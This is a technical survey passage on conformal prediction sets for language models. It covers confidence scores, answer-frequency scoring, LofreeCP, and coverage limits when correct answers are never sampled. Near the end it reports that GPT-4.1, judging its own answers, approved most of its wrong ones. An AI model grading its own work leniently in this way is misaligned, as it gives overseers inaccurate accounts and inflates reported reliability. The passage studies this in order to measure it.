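To get finer scores, Sun and colleagues asked each model ten questions per case instead of one. These were either paraphrases of the task or narrower questions about it, such as whether two sentences share much of their wording. They combined the ten responses with a logistic regression fitted on labelled data. With the narrower questions, the median number of levels rose to 228 and the share of cases on the most common level fell to 3%. Ranking did not reliably improve. It was better than with stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 pairs with the narrower questions and 9 of the 25 with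 the paraphrases. The gains were mostly in weaker models, and the narrower questions made GPT-4.1-mini's ranking much worse on the biomedical questions.

When Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimal places, ranking got worse in all six pairs they tested. For GPT-4o-mini on the biomedical questions, their measure of ranking fell from 0.936 to 0.580. They conclude that the extra digits were noise.

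The comparison uses PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is different from the AUC in the identity above. PR-AUC seems to be inflated for coarse scores here. GPT-5-nano gave the same confidence on every case, which cannot rank anything, yet its PR-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.83. That is halfway between 1 and the share of positive cases, which is the result if the calculation joins the two ends of the curve with a straight line. A random score with many levels would get only about 0.62 to 0.66. The comparison therefore favours stated confidence, and combining queries may help more often than the counts suggest. The distortion is probably small for strong models, since their precision stays close to 1 along most of the curve. It also can't explain the drop with three decimals, because 0.580 is lower than a random score would get.

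Sun and colleagues did not build conformal sets, so the implications for set size are inferred from their results. On a yes/no question, a stated confidence c gives the chosen answer a score of 1 − c and the other answer a score of c. Six confidence levels therefore allow at most twelve scores. If 58% of the cases share a level and the model is right on 90% of those, then about 52% of all correct answers share one score, and coverage jumps by about 52 points when the threshold reaches that score. Whether this matters depends on where the jump falls. If the most common level is also the highest, coverage goes from 0 to 52%, which is harmless with a target of 90%. With the same target, a jump from 45% to 97% would force coverage seven points too high. Replacing stated confidence with a finer score would remove the jump, but the sets might still grow if the new score ranked answers less well.

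One of their results does not carry over to conformal prediction. Temperature scaling of GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities raised the share of cases that a user could accept at a 5% error rate from at most 5% to between 63% and 75%. This happened only because they restricted the user to a fixed grid of thresholds, and most of the unscaled confidences lay above 0.99, too close together for the grid to separate. Conformal prediction would gain nothing from the scaling, because it takes its threshold from the calibration scores instead of a fixed grid.

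### One stated confidence, several answers

Stated confidence is hard to use when there are more than two options, because a conformal set needs a score for every candidate and a model usually states confidence only in the answer it has chosen. A typical prompt, from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), shows the model a question, four options and its own earlier answer. It has the model rate that answer using one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which leaves the other three options without a score.

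In the calibration set, too, the correct answer has no score whenever the model chose a wrong one. Dropping those questions makes the threshold too low, because they are the hard ones that should raise it. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions, and a user calibrates only on these with a target of 90%. If the sets can contain only the model's chosen answer, they will include the correct one on about 63% of new questions.

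Yes/no tasks avoid the problem because one number scores both answers. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) uses this to build conformal sets for a language model's verdicts on whether a response meets a criterion. The score is the distance between the model's output and the label, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An output of 0.8 gives "yes" a score of 0.2 and "no" a score of 0.8.

With four options, a user could give the model's chosen answer its stated confidence c and divide the remaining 1 − c equally among the other three. This is valid, but those three always tie. If c is above 25%, every set is empty, contains only the chosen answer, or contains all four options, so the sets can help the user decide whether to trust the model's answer but can't narrow the options to two.

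Asking about each option separately, as in the nine-question example, gives a shortlist but takes one query per option. Asking for all the probabilities at once takes fewer queries. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, prompt the model to list every possible answer with a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1. On open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above" to cover any answer the model has not named.

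They compared this with asking for a single answer and its confidence. The figures below are AUCs on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They measure how well confidence in the model's top answer separates the questions it got right from those it got wrong:

| Model | Single confidence | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.658 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.656 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.648 | 0.760 |
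| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.689 | 0.733 |

The full distribution was better for all four models, although the gain was small for the two Qwen models. It was also better calibrated.

Their experiments also show that rescaling within each question can change the order across questions. When they dropped the instruction that the probabilities must add up to 1, GPT-4.1's AUC on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.760 to 0.680. Dividing each question's probabilities by their total raised it to 0.750. On open-ended questions, the same division lowered the AUC from 0.733 to 0.674.

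A stated distribution supplies everything the conformal procedure needs, but Wang, Ma and Liu did not use it to build prediction sets. Their AUC covers only the top answer, while the size of a set also depends on the answers below it. A stated distribution would probably give smaller sets than a single confidence divided equally, but this has not been measured.

Conformal studies of multiple-choice questions often avoid this obstacle by using token probabilities, which score every option at once. Machcha and colleagues had each model answer with one letter and recorded the values for all the options. For GPT models, they used the provider's list of the most likely tokens. That list must include every option, so the five alternatives that OpenAI now reports would be too few for a benchmark with ten options per question.

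### Better ranking in an unchanged procedure

The most direct way to test the effect of ranking is to change only the score, as Boman did for image classifiers, keeping the network and the conformal procedure fixed. With a ResNet50 network on CIFAR-100, the sets averaged 6.71 labels under a version of APS and 2.78 under the best score, over error levels from 0.1% up to the network's own error rate of about 15%. The best score measured how far an image lay from the average image of a class, using the network's internal features instead of its output probabilities. With two of the other three networks, however, the same distance gave smaller sets on CIFAR-100 when Boman computed it from the output probabilities, so the internal features were not always the reason for the gain.

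Free-form answers have no fixed classes to average over, so scores for language models have to use internal features differently. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a classifier on a model's internal states and builds conformal sets from a statement's distance to the plane that separates the classes. This distance ranks statements, even though it is not a probability and has no natural scale.

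Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested an internal score on question answering. They sampled 10 to 50 responses to each question. At every layer of the network, they measured how much more probable the question made each response by applying the model's output layer to that layer's internal states, with and without the question. They added up the differences over all layers and rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1 within each question. An answer's confidence was the average of its frequency among the responses and the mean rescaled total of the responses that gave it.

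The baseline, SConU-Pro, uses only the model's outputs. Both methods used the same sampled answers and the same conformal procedure, with a coverage target of 70%:

| Benchmark and model | Baseline: coverage | Baseline: set size | Internal: coverage | Internal: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, Qwen 7B | 76.8% | 1.70 | 77.4% | 1.63 |
| MedMCQA, Llama 8B | 77.3% | 1.64 | 77.9% | 1.58 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B | 78.5% | 2.30 | 80.8% | 1.98 |
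| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | 79.1% | 2.24 | 81.3% | 1.92 |
| CoQA, Qwen 7B | 77.7% | 2.42 | 77.4% | 2.09 |
| CoQA, Llama 8B | 78.0% | 2.36 | 77.9% | 2.03 |

The internal score made the sets about 4% smaller on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and about 14% smaller on the two open-ended benchmarks. Coverage rose or stayed about the same, so the smaller sets did not come from missing more correct answers. Ranking the answers better should have this effect, and Wang, Kuang and colleagues give that explanation.

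Coverage is well above 70% in every row, which suggests that ties remain. The rescaling within each question may be part of the cause. On multiple-choice questions each response is a single token, so if all the samples agree, their totals are identical and the formula turns them all into 0. Every unanimous answer therefore gets a confidence of 0.5, although unanimous answers are usually more likely to be correct. Breaking these ties, or treating unanimous answers differently, might shrink the sets further.

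The largest gains came when calibration and test questions were from different subjects. Across five models on MMLU-Pro, the average set shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80, and the share of sets that missed the correct answer fell from 14.4% to 11.9%. Questions from different subjects are not exchangeable, so neither method has a coverage guarantee here. The result is some evidence that the score is robust, but the comparison within a single benchmark tests ranking more cleanly.

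All of this requires access to the model's internal states. With a black-box model, a user could compute only one part of the score, the answer frequency.

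## Using answer frequency as the score for a black-box model

Anyone who can send questions to a model can count how often it repeats an answer. To turn these counts into nonconformity scores, the user

1. asks the model the same question m times, with some randomness in the output,
2. merges answers that mean the same thing, and
3. gives each answer a score of 1 minus its frequency, the share of the m samples that gave it.

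If ten samples give "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once, the answers score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The user scores the correct answers to the labelled questions in the same way, and the rest is ordinary split conformal prediction.

The right way to merge answers depends on the task. Mouzouni converts "42" and "42.0" to the same number, matches multiple-choice responses by option, and runs code to see whether it passes its tests. For free text, *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) merges two answers if each implies the other according to a language-inference model.

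Merging answers that mean the same thing can change which answer is most frequent. If ten samples include "42" twice, "42.0" twice and "43" three times, "43" is the most frequent answer until the user merges "42" and "42.0", which together appear four times. Mouzouni measured how merging affects set size for GPT-4.1, using a score based on each answer's position in the frequency list. Merging cut the average set from 1.81 answers to 1.10 on multiple-choice questions about films, and made sets 21% smaller on MMLU. Poor merging makes the sets larger but leaves the coverage guarantee intact. However, if a merged group mixes right and wrong answers, coverage means only that the set contains the group.

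### How many samples it takes

A frequency from ten samples is a crude estimate of a probability. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the frequency over m samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, and about 95% of the time it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is largest at p = 1/2. To be within one percentage point in that case, the user needs

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{m}} \le 0.01, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 = 9{,}604.$$

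Su and colleagues use this calculation to argue that estimating probabilities by sampling is impractical. The calculation assumes the worst case, and a probability of 5% or 95% would need only about 1,800 samples, but their conclusion still holds. Mouzouni estimates that ten GPT-4.1 samples for each of 3,231 benchmark questions cost at most $84. At the same prices, 9,604 samples per question would cost about $81,000.

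Prediction sets depend only on the order of the scores, and estimating a rough order takes far fewer samples than estimating the probabilities accurately. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time, the probability that this answer makes up more than half of the samples is 85% for ten samples, 95% for twenty and 98% for thirty. Mouzouni proves that 58 samples are enough for 99%.

Ranking answers with similar probabilities takes many samples. If one answer has a probability of 45% and another 40%, it takes about 900 samples to put them in the right order 95% of the time. Coverage holds for any order, so the user doesn't have to rank such answers correctly. More samples usually improve the order, which tends to make the sets smaller.

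The gain from extra samples seems to fade quickly for strong models. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was wrong on 6.4% of questions with one sample, 4.6% with ten and 4.6% with twenty. On MMLU the figures were 21.2%, 20.4% and 20.0%. Sets of several answers also depend on the order of the less frequent answers, and extra samples may help more with that. Su and colleagues varied the number of samples from 10 to 40 for Llama-2-13b on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The sets tended to shrink with more samples, especially at low error levels, although at an error level of 20% they were larger with 15 samples than with 10.

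With few samples, the score is also coarse because a frequency over m samples can take only m + 1 values. The resulting ties can enlarge the prediction sets.

### Sampling noise and coverage

With ten samples, the frequency of an answer with 50% probability has a standard error of 16 percentage points. This much noise will put some answers in the wrong order. Coverage still holds because the noisy frequency is itself the score, and the noise affects labelled and new questions in the same way.

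Mouzouni points out that the samples for one question don't have to be independent. Dependence can make the order worse and the sets larger, but coverage requires only that the questions, with their samples, are exchangeable. The number of samples can vary too. A user may stop early when the answers agree, provided that the same stopping rule applies to labelled and new questions and doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

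Calibrating with 20 samples per question and then taking only 5 for each new one to save money breaks the guarantee. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so an answer must make up at least 15% of the samples, and the model gives the correct answer to some question 30% of the time. With 20 samples, that answer must appear at least three times, which happens with a probability of 96%. With 5 samples, it must appear at least once, but the probability of that is only 83%, so the chance of missing it rises from 4% to 17%.

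### LofreeCP

Su and colleagues designed a score called LofreeCP to separate answers that have the same frequency. The name is short for "logit-free conformal prediction"; logits are the raw numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities. The score combines the frequency F(y) of an answer y with two other quantities.

The first is the *normalised entropy* of the samples, which measures how scattered they are:

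$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_a F(a)\log F(a),$$

where the sum runs over the distinct answers to question x. It is 0 if all m samples agree and 1 if they are all different. Every answer to a question has the same entropy, so this term can separate only answers to different questions. To justify it, Su and colleagues show that the higher the entropy, the more often Llama-2-7b failed to produce the correct answer in any sample.

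The other quantity is the *semantic similarity* S(y) between an answer and the most frequent answer to the same question. Su and colleagues use FastText, a word-embedding tool, to represent each answer as a vector, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If two less common answers tie, the one closer in meaning to the most frequent answer gets the better score. The most frequent answer's score has no similarity term.

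The full score is

$$s(x,y) = -F(y) + \lambda_1 H(x) - \lambda_2 S(y),$$

where the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much the two additions matter. Using −F(y) instead of 1 − F(y) leaves the order unchanged.

### Why a weighted sum does more than break ties

The following table shows the leading answers to three questions, each with ten samples. To isolate the entropy term, set $\lambda_2$ to 0.

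| How the ten samples split | Frequency of leading answer | Normalised entropy | Score, $\lambda_1$ = 0.5 | Score, $\lambda_1$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.41 | −0.50 | −0.29 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.29 | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.53 | −0.33 | −0.07 |

The last two questions tie on frequency, and either weight breaks the tie in favour of the 6–4 split. The larger weight also moves that answer above the one with a frequency of 0.7.

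The similarity term can reorder answers within a question. Suppose the leading answer has a frequency of 0.5, the runner-up has a frequency of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.9, and $\lambda_2$ is 0.2. Ignoring the entropy, which is the same for both, the leading answer scores −0.50 and the runner-up scores −0.40 − 0.18 = −0.58. The runner-up has the lower score and now ranks first, partly because the leading answer's score includes no similarity term.

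A weighted sum is a pure tie-breaker only if the added terms are too small to reverse the order of two different frequencies. With 20 samples, neighbouring frequencies differ by 0.05, so if similarities lie between 0 and 1, weights that add up to less than 0.05 cannot reverse their order. Su and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, so nearly every combination could reorder answers. Reordering can enlarge a set if the new order is worse, whereas pure tie-breaking cannot. The grid includes zero for both weights, so the search can still choose frequency alone.

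They used half of each dataset for calibration, a quarter to choose the weights and a quarter for testing, and averaged the results over 50 trials. The choice of weights depended partly on the calibration set, because they computed a threshold for each pair of weights from the calibration questions and then tested it on the questions reserved for choosing the weights. A pair whose threshold was too low by chance would have had an advantage because its sets would have been small. With 5,000 calibration questions for TriviaQA, this effect should be tiny. A user with only a hundred labelled questions would be safer choosing the weights without using the calibration set.

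### How LofreeCP performed

Su and colleagues compared LofreeCP with three conformal methods that use internal probabilities: ordinary split conformal prediction, the SAPS score described earlier, and Conformal Language Modeling, which Victor Quach and colleagues published in 2023. Llama-2-13b answered questions from TriviaQA and from WebQuestions, a collection of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The table compares LofreeCP with whichever of the three had the smallest sets:

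| Dataset | Error level | LofreeCP: coverage | LofreeCP: set size | Best with probabilities: coverage | Best with probabilities: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | 80.1% | 2.19 | 80.3% | 2.25 |
| TriviaQA | 25% | 75.3% | 1.43 | 75.2% | 1.55 |
| TriviaQA | 30% | 70.3% | 1.08 | 70.3% | 1.21 |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 65.1% | 0.90 | 65.0% | 0.96 |
| WebQuestions | 35% | 65.1% | 5.33 | 65.3% | 4.54 |
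| WebQuestions | 40% | 60.0% | 2.68 | 60.5% | 2.86 |
| WebQuestions | 45% | 55.1% | 1.60 | 55.0% | 1.81 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 50.3% | 1.06 | 50.1% | 1.27 |

Coverage was close to the target everywhere, and LofreeCP had the smaller sets in seven of the eight rows. The exception was WebQuestions at an error level of 35%, the lowest tested on that dataset. With another model, WizardLM, LofreeCP also had larger sets at the lower of two error levels on TriviaQA. Its sets averaged 4.07 answers at 25%, against 3.01 for the best alternative, but 1.92 at 30%, against 2.15. This is probably because a low error level forces the threshold to admit answers that appeared only once or twice, which frequency separates poorly.

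LofreeCP also did well on multiple-choice questions. With 20 samples per question and an error level of 20%, it had the smallest sets, or tied for the smallest, in 12 of 16 MMLU subjects.

Su and colleagues attribute the gains partly to avoiding the model's miscalibrated probabilities, but miscalibration alone cannot explain them, because any distortion that preserves the order of the scores leaves the prediction sets unchanged. LofreeCP must have ordered the answers better, and tuning two weights probably helped.

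These models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the set sizes are a poor guide to what a user would get today. The comparison between scores on the same model is more likely to hold for current models.

### The cost of using frequency alone

Su and colleagues also tested the score with one or both of its added terms, entropy and similarity, removed. On TriviaQA with 20 samples and an error level of 20%, frequency alone gave sets of nearly 6.5 answers on average, while the full score gave 4.27, about a third fewer. Adding only entropy or only similarity also made the sets smaller, but by less than adding both. The full score's sets are about twice as large here as in the main comparison at the same error level, so the set-ups evidently differ and only the relative sizes are informative.

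Frequency alone also had the highest coverage at every error level. Ties at the threshold produce both overcoverage and large sets, so this is good evidence that coarseness inflates the sets. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from ties, because the added terms also reorder answers. Running frequency alone with and without random tie-breaking would test the effect of ties more directly.

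### Averages below one

LofreeCP's sets on TriviaQA averaged 0.90 answers at an error level of 35%, so at least 10% of them were empty. At 45%, they averaged 0.66 answers, so at least a third were empty.

This happens when the user accepts a higher error rate than that of the model's most frequent answer. Always returning Llama-2-13b's most frequent answer covered 66.5% of the questions, above the 65% target. The conformal sets covered 65.1% because they were empty for some questions. The smaller average set size therefore does not help a user who wants an answer to every question. That user could add the most frequent answer to each empty set, which cannot lower coverage.

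Empty sets can still be useful as warnings. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* interprets an empty set as a sign that a case is too unusual to fit any class. With a frequency score, an empty set simply means that the model gave no answer often enough to meet the threshold.

### Frequency scores on newer models

Mouzouni tested plain frequency as the score on the GPT-4.1 family, with ten samples per question and a 90% coverage target. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's answer sets had 95.2% coverage and averaged 1.00 answers, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's had 92.4% coverage and averaged 1.02. A score based only on each answer's position in the frequency list gave GPT-4.1-nano 95.0% coverage, but its sets averaged 1.35 answers. Position allows fewer distinctions than frequency. A position threshold of 2 includes every runner-up, however rare, while a frequency threshold includes a runner-up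 only if it appears often enough.

An APS score built from the same frequencies gave larger sets than plain frequency for all three GPT-4.1 models on GSM8K, with average sizes from 1.12 to 1.61. Its coverage was also higher, at 96.8% to 97.6%, so the comparison doesn't show that APS ordered the answers worse.

Frequencies work best for short answers, because two long responses rarely match word for word. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* uses LofreeCP's formula to judge the reliability of long answers in a model's training data, and lowers the sampling temperature to 0.15 so that answers repeat. Its version of the formula uses an answer's raw count instead of its share of the samples. Different counts are at least 1 apart, so with modest weights the other two terms would only break ties between answers with the same count.

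### Entropy and groups of meanings

Many other black-box scores start from repeated samples. Mbacke and colleagues note that most heuristic confidence scores for language models summarise the variation among several responses in a single number. Such a number can help a user decide whether to trust the model on a question, but not which candidate answer to choose, because all the candidates get the same value.

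Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, tested how well entropy separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. They calculated it once from token probabilities and once from the frequencies of 20 sampled answers. These are the average AUCs for six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Entropy from token probabilities | Entropy from 20 samples |
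|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| MedMCQA | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| MedQA | 0.599 | 0.598 |

The safer conclusion is that frequencies do about as well as the model's probabilities, although Yang and Liu conclude that they generally do better. Each answer was a single token sampled at a temperature of 1, so the frequencies are essentially noisy estimates of those probabilities. It is still useful to know that 20 samples lose so little. Yang and Liu define the conformal score separately from the entropies, as 1 minus the model's "output score" for an answer. To use this score with a black-box model, the user has to replace the output score with the answer's frequency.

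The label "black-box" is more misleading for *TECP* (Xu and Lu, 2025). The paper describes its method as logit-free and first defines a score based on how many samples agree in meaning, but the score it actually uses sums the entropy of the model's next-token distribution over every position in the answer. Computing this requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which commercial providers don't reveal even when they return some token probabilities. The sum also tends to grow with answer length, so long answers look less reliable. At an error level of 10%, the sets contained close to 9 of the 10 sampled responses. Some of those responses may be duplicates, so this figure isn't comparable with LofreeCP's, which counts distinct answers.

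*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) measures uncertainty without token probabilities by grouping sampled responses by meaning. The method converts each response into a vector with a sentence encoder, clusters the vectors, and computes the entropy of the clusters. It then raises this uncertainty score if the main cluster looks fragile, for example because its members differ a lot. On TriviaQA, the adjusted score separated right from wrong responses with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for token entropy.

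The adjustment addresses a weakness of frequency: a model can repeat the same mistake. In an illustration by Karimi and colleagues, nine of ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. Plain frequency would give Sydney a score of 0.1, where lower is better, and Canberra 0.9. The adjustment raises the uncertainty from 0.55 to 0.62, past a cutoff of 0.58, so the system declines to answer. Their score applies to the whole question and is mainly used to decide whether to answer. The guarantee therefore differs too, limiting the error rate among the answers the system gives.

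In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) builds a set of answers instead. The model first produces five clarified versions of the question, then several answers to each. Azizi groups the answers by meaning and scores each group by the share of answers in more common groups. If three groups hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers, their scores are 0, 0.6 and 0.9. The most common group always scores 0, so the set is never empty.

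Azizi then divides each score by

$$1 + U_{\text{between}} + \lambda\, U_{\text{within}},$$

which gives larger sets to questions on which the samples disagree. $U_{\text{between}}$ measures disagreement between the clarified versions, which suggests that the original question was ambiguous. "What is the capital of South Africa?" has three valid answers, depending on the branch of government. $U_{\text{within}}$ measures disagreement among answers to the same version, which suggests that the model doesn't know. Azizi chooses λ on one set of labelled questions and computes the final threshold on another, which avoids the overlap in LofreeCP's tuning. The extra term made little difference to efficiency, since setting λ to 0 gave sets of similar average size.

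## When the model never produces a correct answer

A frequency-based prediction set contains only answers the model sampled, so if none of ten samples is correct, no threshold can put the correct answer in the set. This is consistent with the coverage guarantee, which holds for any model, even one that is always wrong, because the guarantee concerns the correct answer's score. A low enough score puts an answer in the set only if it is among the sampled answers.

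### Score coverage and set coverage

The proof limits how often the new correct answer's score exceeds the threshold. *Score coverage* is the probability that the score doesn't exceed the threshold, and *set coverage* is the probability that the set contains the correct answer. The two are equal on multiple-choice questions if the user scores every option, including options that no sample chose. At worst, the threshold rises until every option is in the set, as probably happened on MMLU-Pro in the cascade of Dou and colleagues. With free text, nobody can list every possible answer, so the two can differ.

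Suppose a user samples ten answers to each of 500 labelled questions, and for 75 of the questions (15%) none of the ten is correct. If the same proportion holds for new questions, a set containing every sampled answer covers 85% of them, and no score or threshold can raise that coverage.

One option is to give unsampled answers an infinite score. With a 90% target, k is 451, but only 425 of the correct answers have finite scores, so the threshold is infinite and every sampled answer goes into the set. Score coverage is 100% and set coverage is about 85%. With an 80% target, k is 401 and the threshold is finite. A correct answer at or below a finite threshold must have appeared in the samples, so score coverage equals set coverage and the guarantee applies to the returned set, as the user expects. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives the same condition,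 that the target must be below the share of calibration questions on which the correct answer appears among the samples. It says it is unrealistic to assume that the correct answer is always sampled.

A frequency score gives unsampled answers a finite score of 1, the worst possible. This ranks them last, as an infinite score would, so the prediction sets are the same. However, a threshold of 1 is easy to mistake for an ordinary one, and a program that checks coverage by comparing the correct answers' scores with it will report 100%.

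In the synthetic experiments of *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) assign a score of 1 to questions with no correct candidate. Their proof treats a score at or below the threshold as equivalent to the set containing a correct answer. This equivalence fails if the threshold reaches 1, because these questions then meet the threshold even though their sets contain no correct answer. The synthetic coverage figures are unaffected because they count only sets that contain a correct answer.

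A finite score for unsampled answers can do more harm if a later step changes the order of the scores. Azizi gives these answers a score of 1, then divides by the disagreement weight from the previous section. With a weight of 2, an unsampled answer ends up at 0.5, ahead of a sampled correct answer with a score of 0.6 and a weight of 1. Suppose the samples lack the correct answer on 5% of questions, and the missing answers all score below the threshold after the division. With a 90% target, set coverage could then be only 85%, even though the samples contain the correct answer on 95% of questions. An infinite score avoids this because it stays infinite after the division.

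Azizi also describes a narrower guarantee. If the user calibrates only on labelled questions whose correct answer appeared in the samples, the sets have 90% coverage among new questions of that kind. In the example with 500 questions, this would guarantee only 76.5% coverage over all questions (90% of 85%).

### How low the cap can be

Azizi measured the cap for three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on six collections of short-answer questions. Each question got 50 samples, ten for each of its five clarified versions, and the coverage target was 90%. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

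| Dataset | Correct answer among the samples | Set coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

Across the three models, set coverage equalled the cap in 16 of 18 cases and reached 90% in only two. The sets are still small, averaging fewer than two answers on SimpleQA, where 63% of them lack the correct one. Set size is therefore a poor warning here that the correct answer is missing, because a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer produces a small set.

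A larger model helped only a little. With the same questions and number of samples, Qwen3-8B produced at least one correct answer for 61.1% of questions, compared with 66.0% for Qwen3-32B.

### A slot for "none of these"

Mouzouni keeps a coverage guarantee by counting "none of these" as correct when no sampled answer is acceptable. The method lists the sampled answers from most to least frequent and adds a "none of these" slot at the end. The score is the position of the first acceptable answer, or of the slot if there is none. The threshold is a whole number, and the set contains everything up to that position, including the slot if the threshold reaches it. A set that includes the slot is flagged to warn that the correct answer may not be among the samples.

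With probability at least 1 − α, the set is guaranteed either to contain an acceptable answer or to carry the flag when none appeared in the samples. The usual proof applies because every question now has a finite score and the scores are still exchangeable, so the new question's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the set contains an acceptable answer if one was sampled. If none was sampled, the score belongs to the extra slot, so the set includes that slot and carries the flag.

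In Mouzouni's example, ten samples of a multiple-choice question give B seven times and C three times, so the list is B, C, and the flag "none of these". A threshold of 2 gives {B, C}, and a threshold of 3 adds the flag. If all ten samples say B, the list is B and "none of these", so a threshold of 2 already includes the flag.

A threshold of 2 or more therefore flags every unanimous question. At exactly 2, it flags only those questions, since any list with two different answers has its extra slot in third place or later. A user would want nearly the opposite, because disagreement among samples is some evidence that the correct answer is missing, as results from Azizi below show.

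### How the flag performed

Mouzouni tested the method on five benchmarks: HumanEval (programming problems), TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about films from BigBench, GSM8K and MMLU. GPT-4.1 answered all five. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano answered GSM8K and MMLU, and two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small, answered those and TruthfulQA. The sets used ten samples per question and a 90% target. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

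| Benchmark | No acceptable answer in 20 samples | Threshold | Set coverage | Covered or flagged | Flagged | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.5% | 1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0% | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | 2.4% | 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 1.00 |
| MMLU | 15.2% | 2 | 83.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% | 1.11 |
| BigBench films | 20.8% | 2 | 79.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% | 1.10 |
| HumanEval | 26.8% | 2 | 70.7% | 96.3% | 72.0% | 1.32 |

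The set sizes do not include the flag. The two flag-related figures for HumanEval come from a second run of the generated code, in which set coverage was 72.0%.

The guarantee held on every benchmark, and coverage never exceeded the cap. Set coverage was above 90% where the model could nearly always produce an acceptable answer, and equal to the cap or just below it elsewhere. Across all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the sets covered at least 94.9% of the questions that had an acceptable answer among 20 samples. Most misses therefore occur because the model can't produce an acceptable answer. The 94.9% figure is only useful for diagnosis after the fact, because a user can't tell which new questions have an acceptable answer among their samples.

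Thresholds and set sizes followed the same pattern on the other four models. On GSM8K, three of them needed only the top answer, and GPT-4.1-nano had a threshold of 2. On MMLU, all four had a threshold of 2, with average set sizes from 1.12 to 1.32. Newer models would leave fewer of these questions without a correct answer, but the same thing would happen on any questions too hard for them.

Mouzouni's flag is very inefficient, and Mouzouni calls it blunt. On MMLU, GPT-4.1's ten samples contained no acceptable answer for about 16% of questions. A perfect detector would need to flag only 6% of questions to leave at most 10% with neither an acceptable answer nor a flag. Mouzouni's method flagged 88.6%.

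A similar minimum applies to systems that either give one answer or abstain. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte: if a model is wrong on a share μ of questions, and μ is above α, any distribution-free method must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. Perfect abstention shows where this comes from. If the system abstains on a share a of the questions, all of which it would have got wrong, its error rate on the rest is (μ − a)/(1 − a). Setting this equal to α and solving for a gives the formula. A model that is wrong 20% of the time must abstain on at least 11% of questions to reach an error rate of 10%.

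The TruthfulQA row is less reliable than the others because a language model supplied the labels. In this row, GPT-4.1 judged its own answers without seeing reference answers. On the other four benchmarks, where answer keys or software tests supplied the labels, Mouzouni found that GPT-4.1 approved between 77% and 94% of its own wrong answers in a single call. If it was similarly lenient on TruthfulQA, true coverage is lower than 97.6% and the samples lack a correct answer on more than 0.5% of the questions. The conformal guarantee still holds, but it applies to answers the judge accepts as correct. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* studies the same problem in systems that write database queries, where the labels come from running the query and can mark wrong queries as correct.

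### Three scores on the same samples

Mouzouni also compared the position score with answer frequency and with a cumulative score of the APS type, using the same ten samples per question. On GSM8K, described in the previous section, the correct answer was usually among the samples. MMLU shows what happens when it is missing too often for the target:

| Model | Position: coverage | Position: set size | Frequency: coverage | Frequency: set size | Cumulative: coverage | Cumulative: set size |
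|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 1.11 | 84.0% | 1.13 | 84.0% | 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8% | 1.12 | 84.2% | 1.13 | 84.2% | 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.2% | 1.17 | 72.0% | 1.20 | 72.0% | 1.20 |

The threshold was 1 for both the frequency score and the cumulative score. Every correct answer met it, even those that were never sampled, so score coverage was 1.000 while the sets covered only 0.72 to 0.84. The two scores have identical results because both sets contain every sampled answer. The position score leaves out third and fourth answers, so its coverage is slightly lower.

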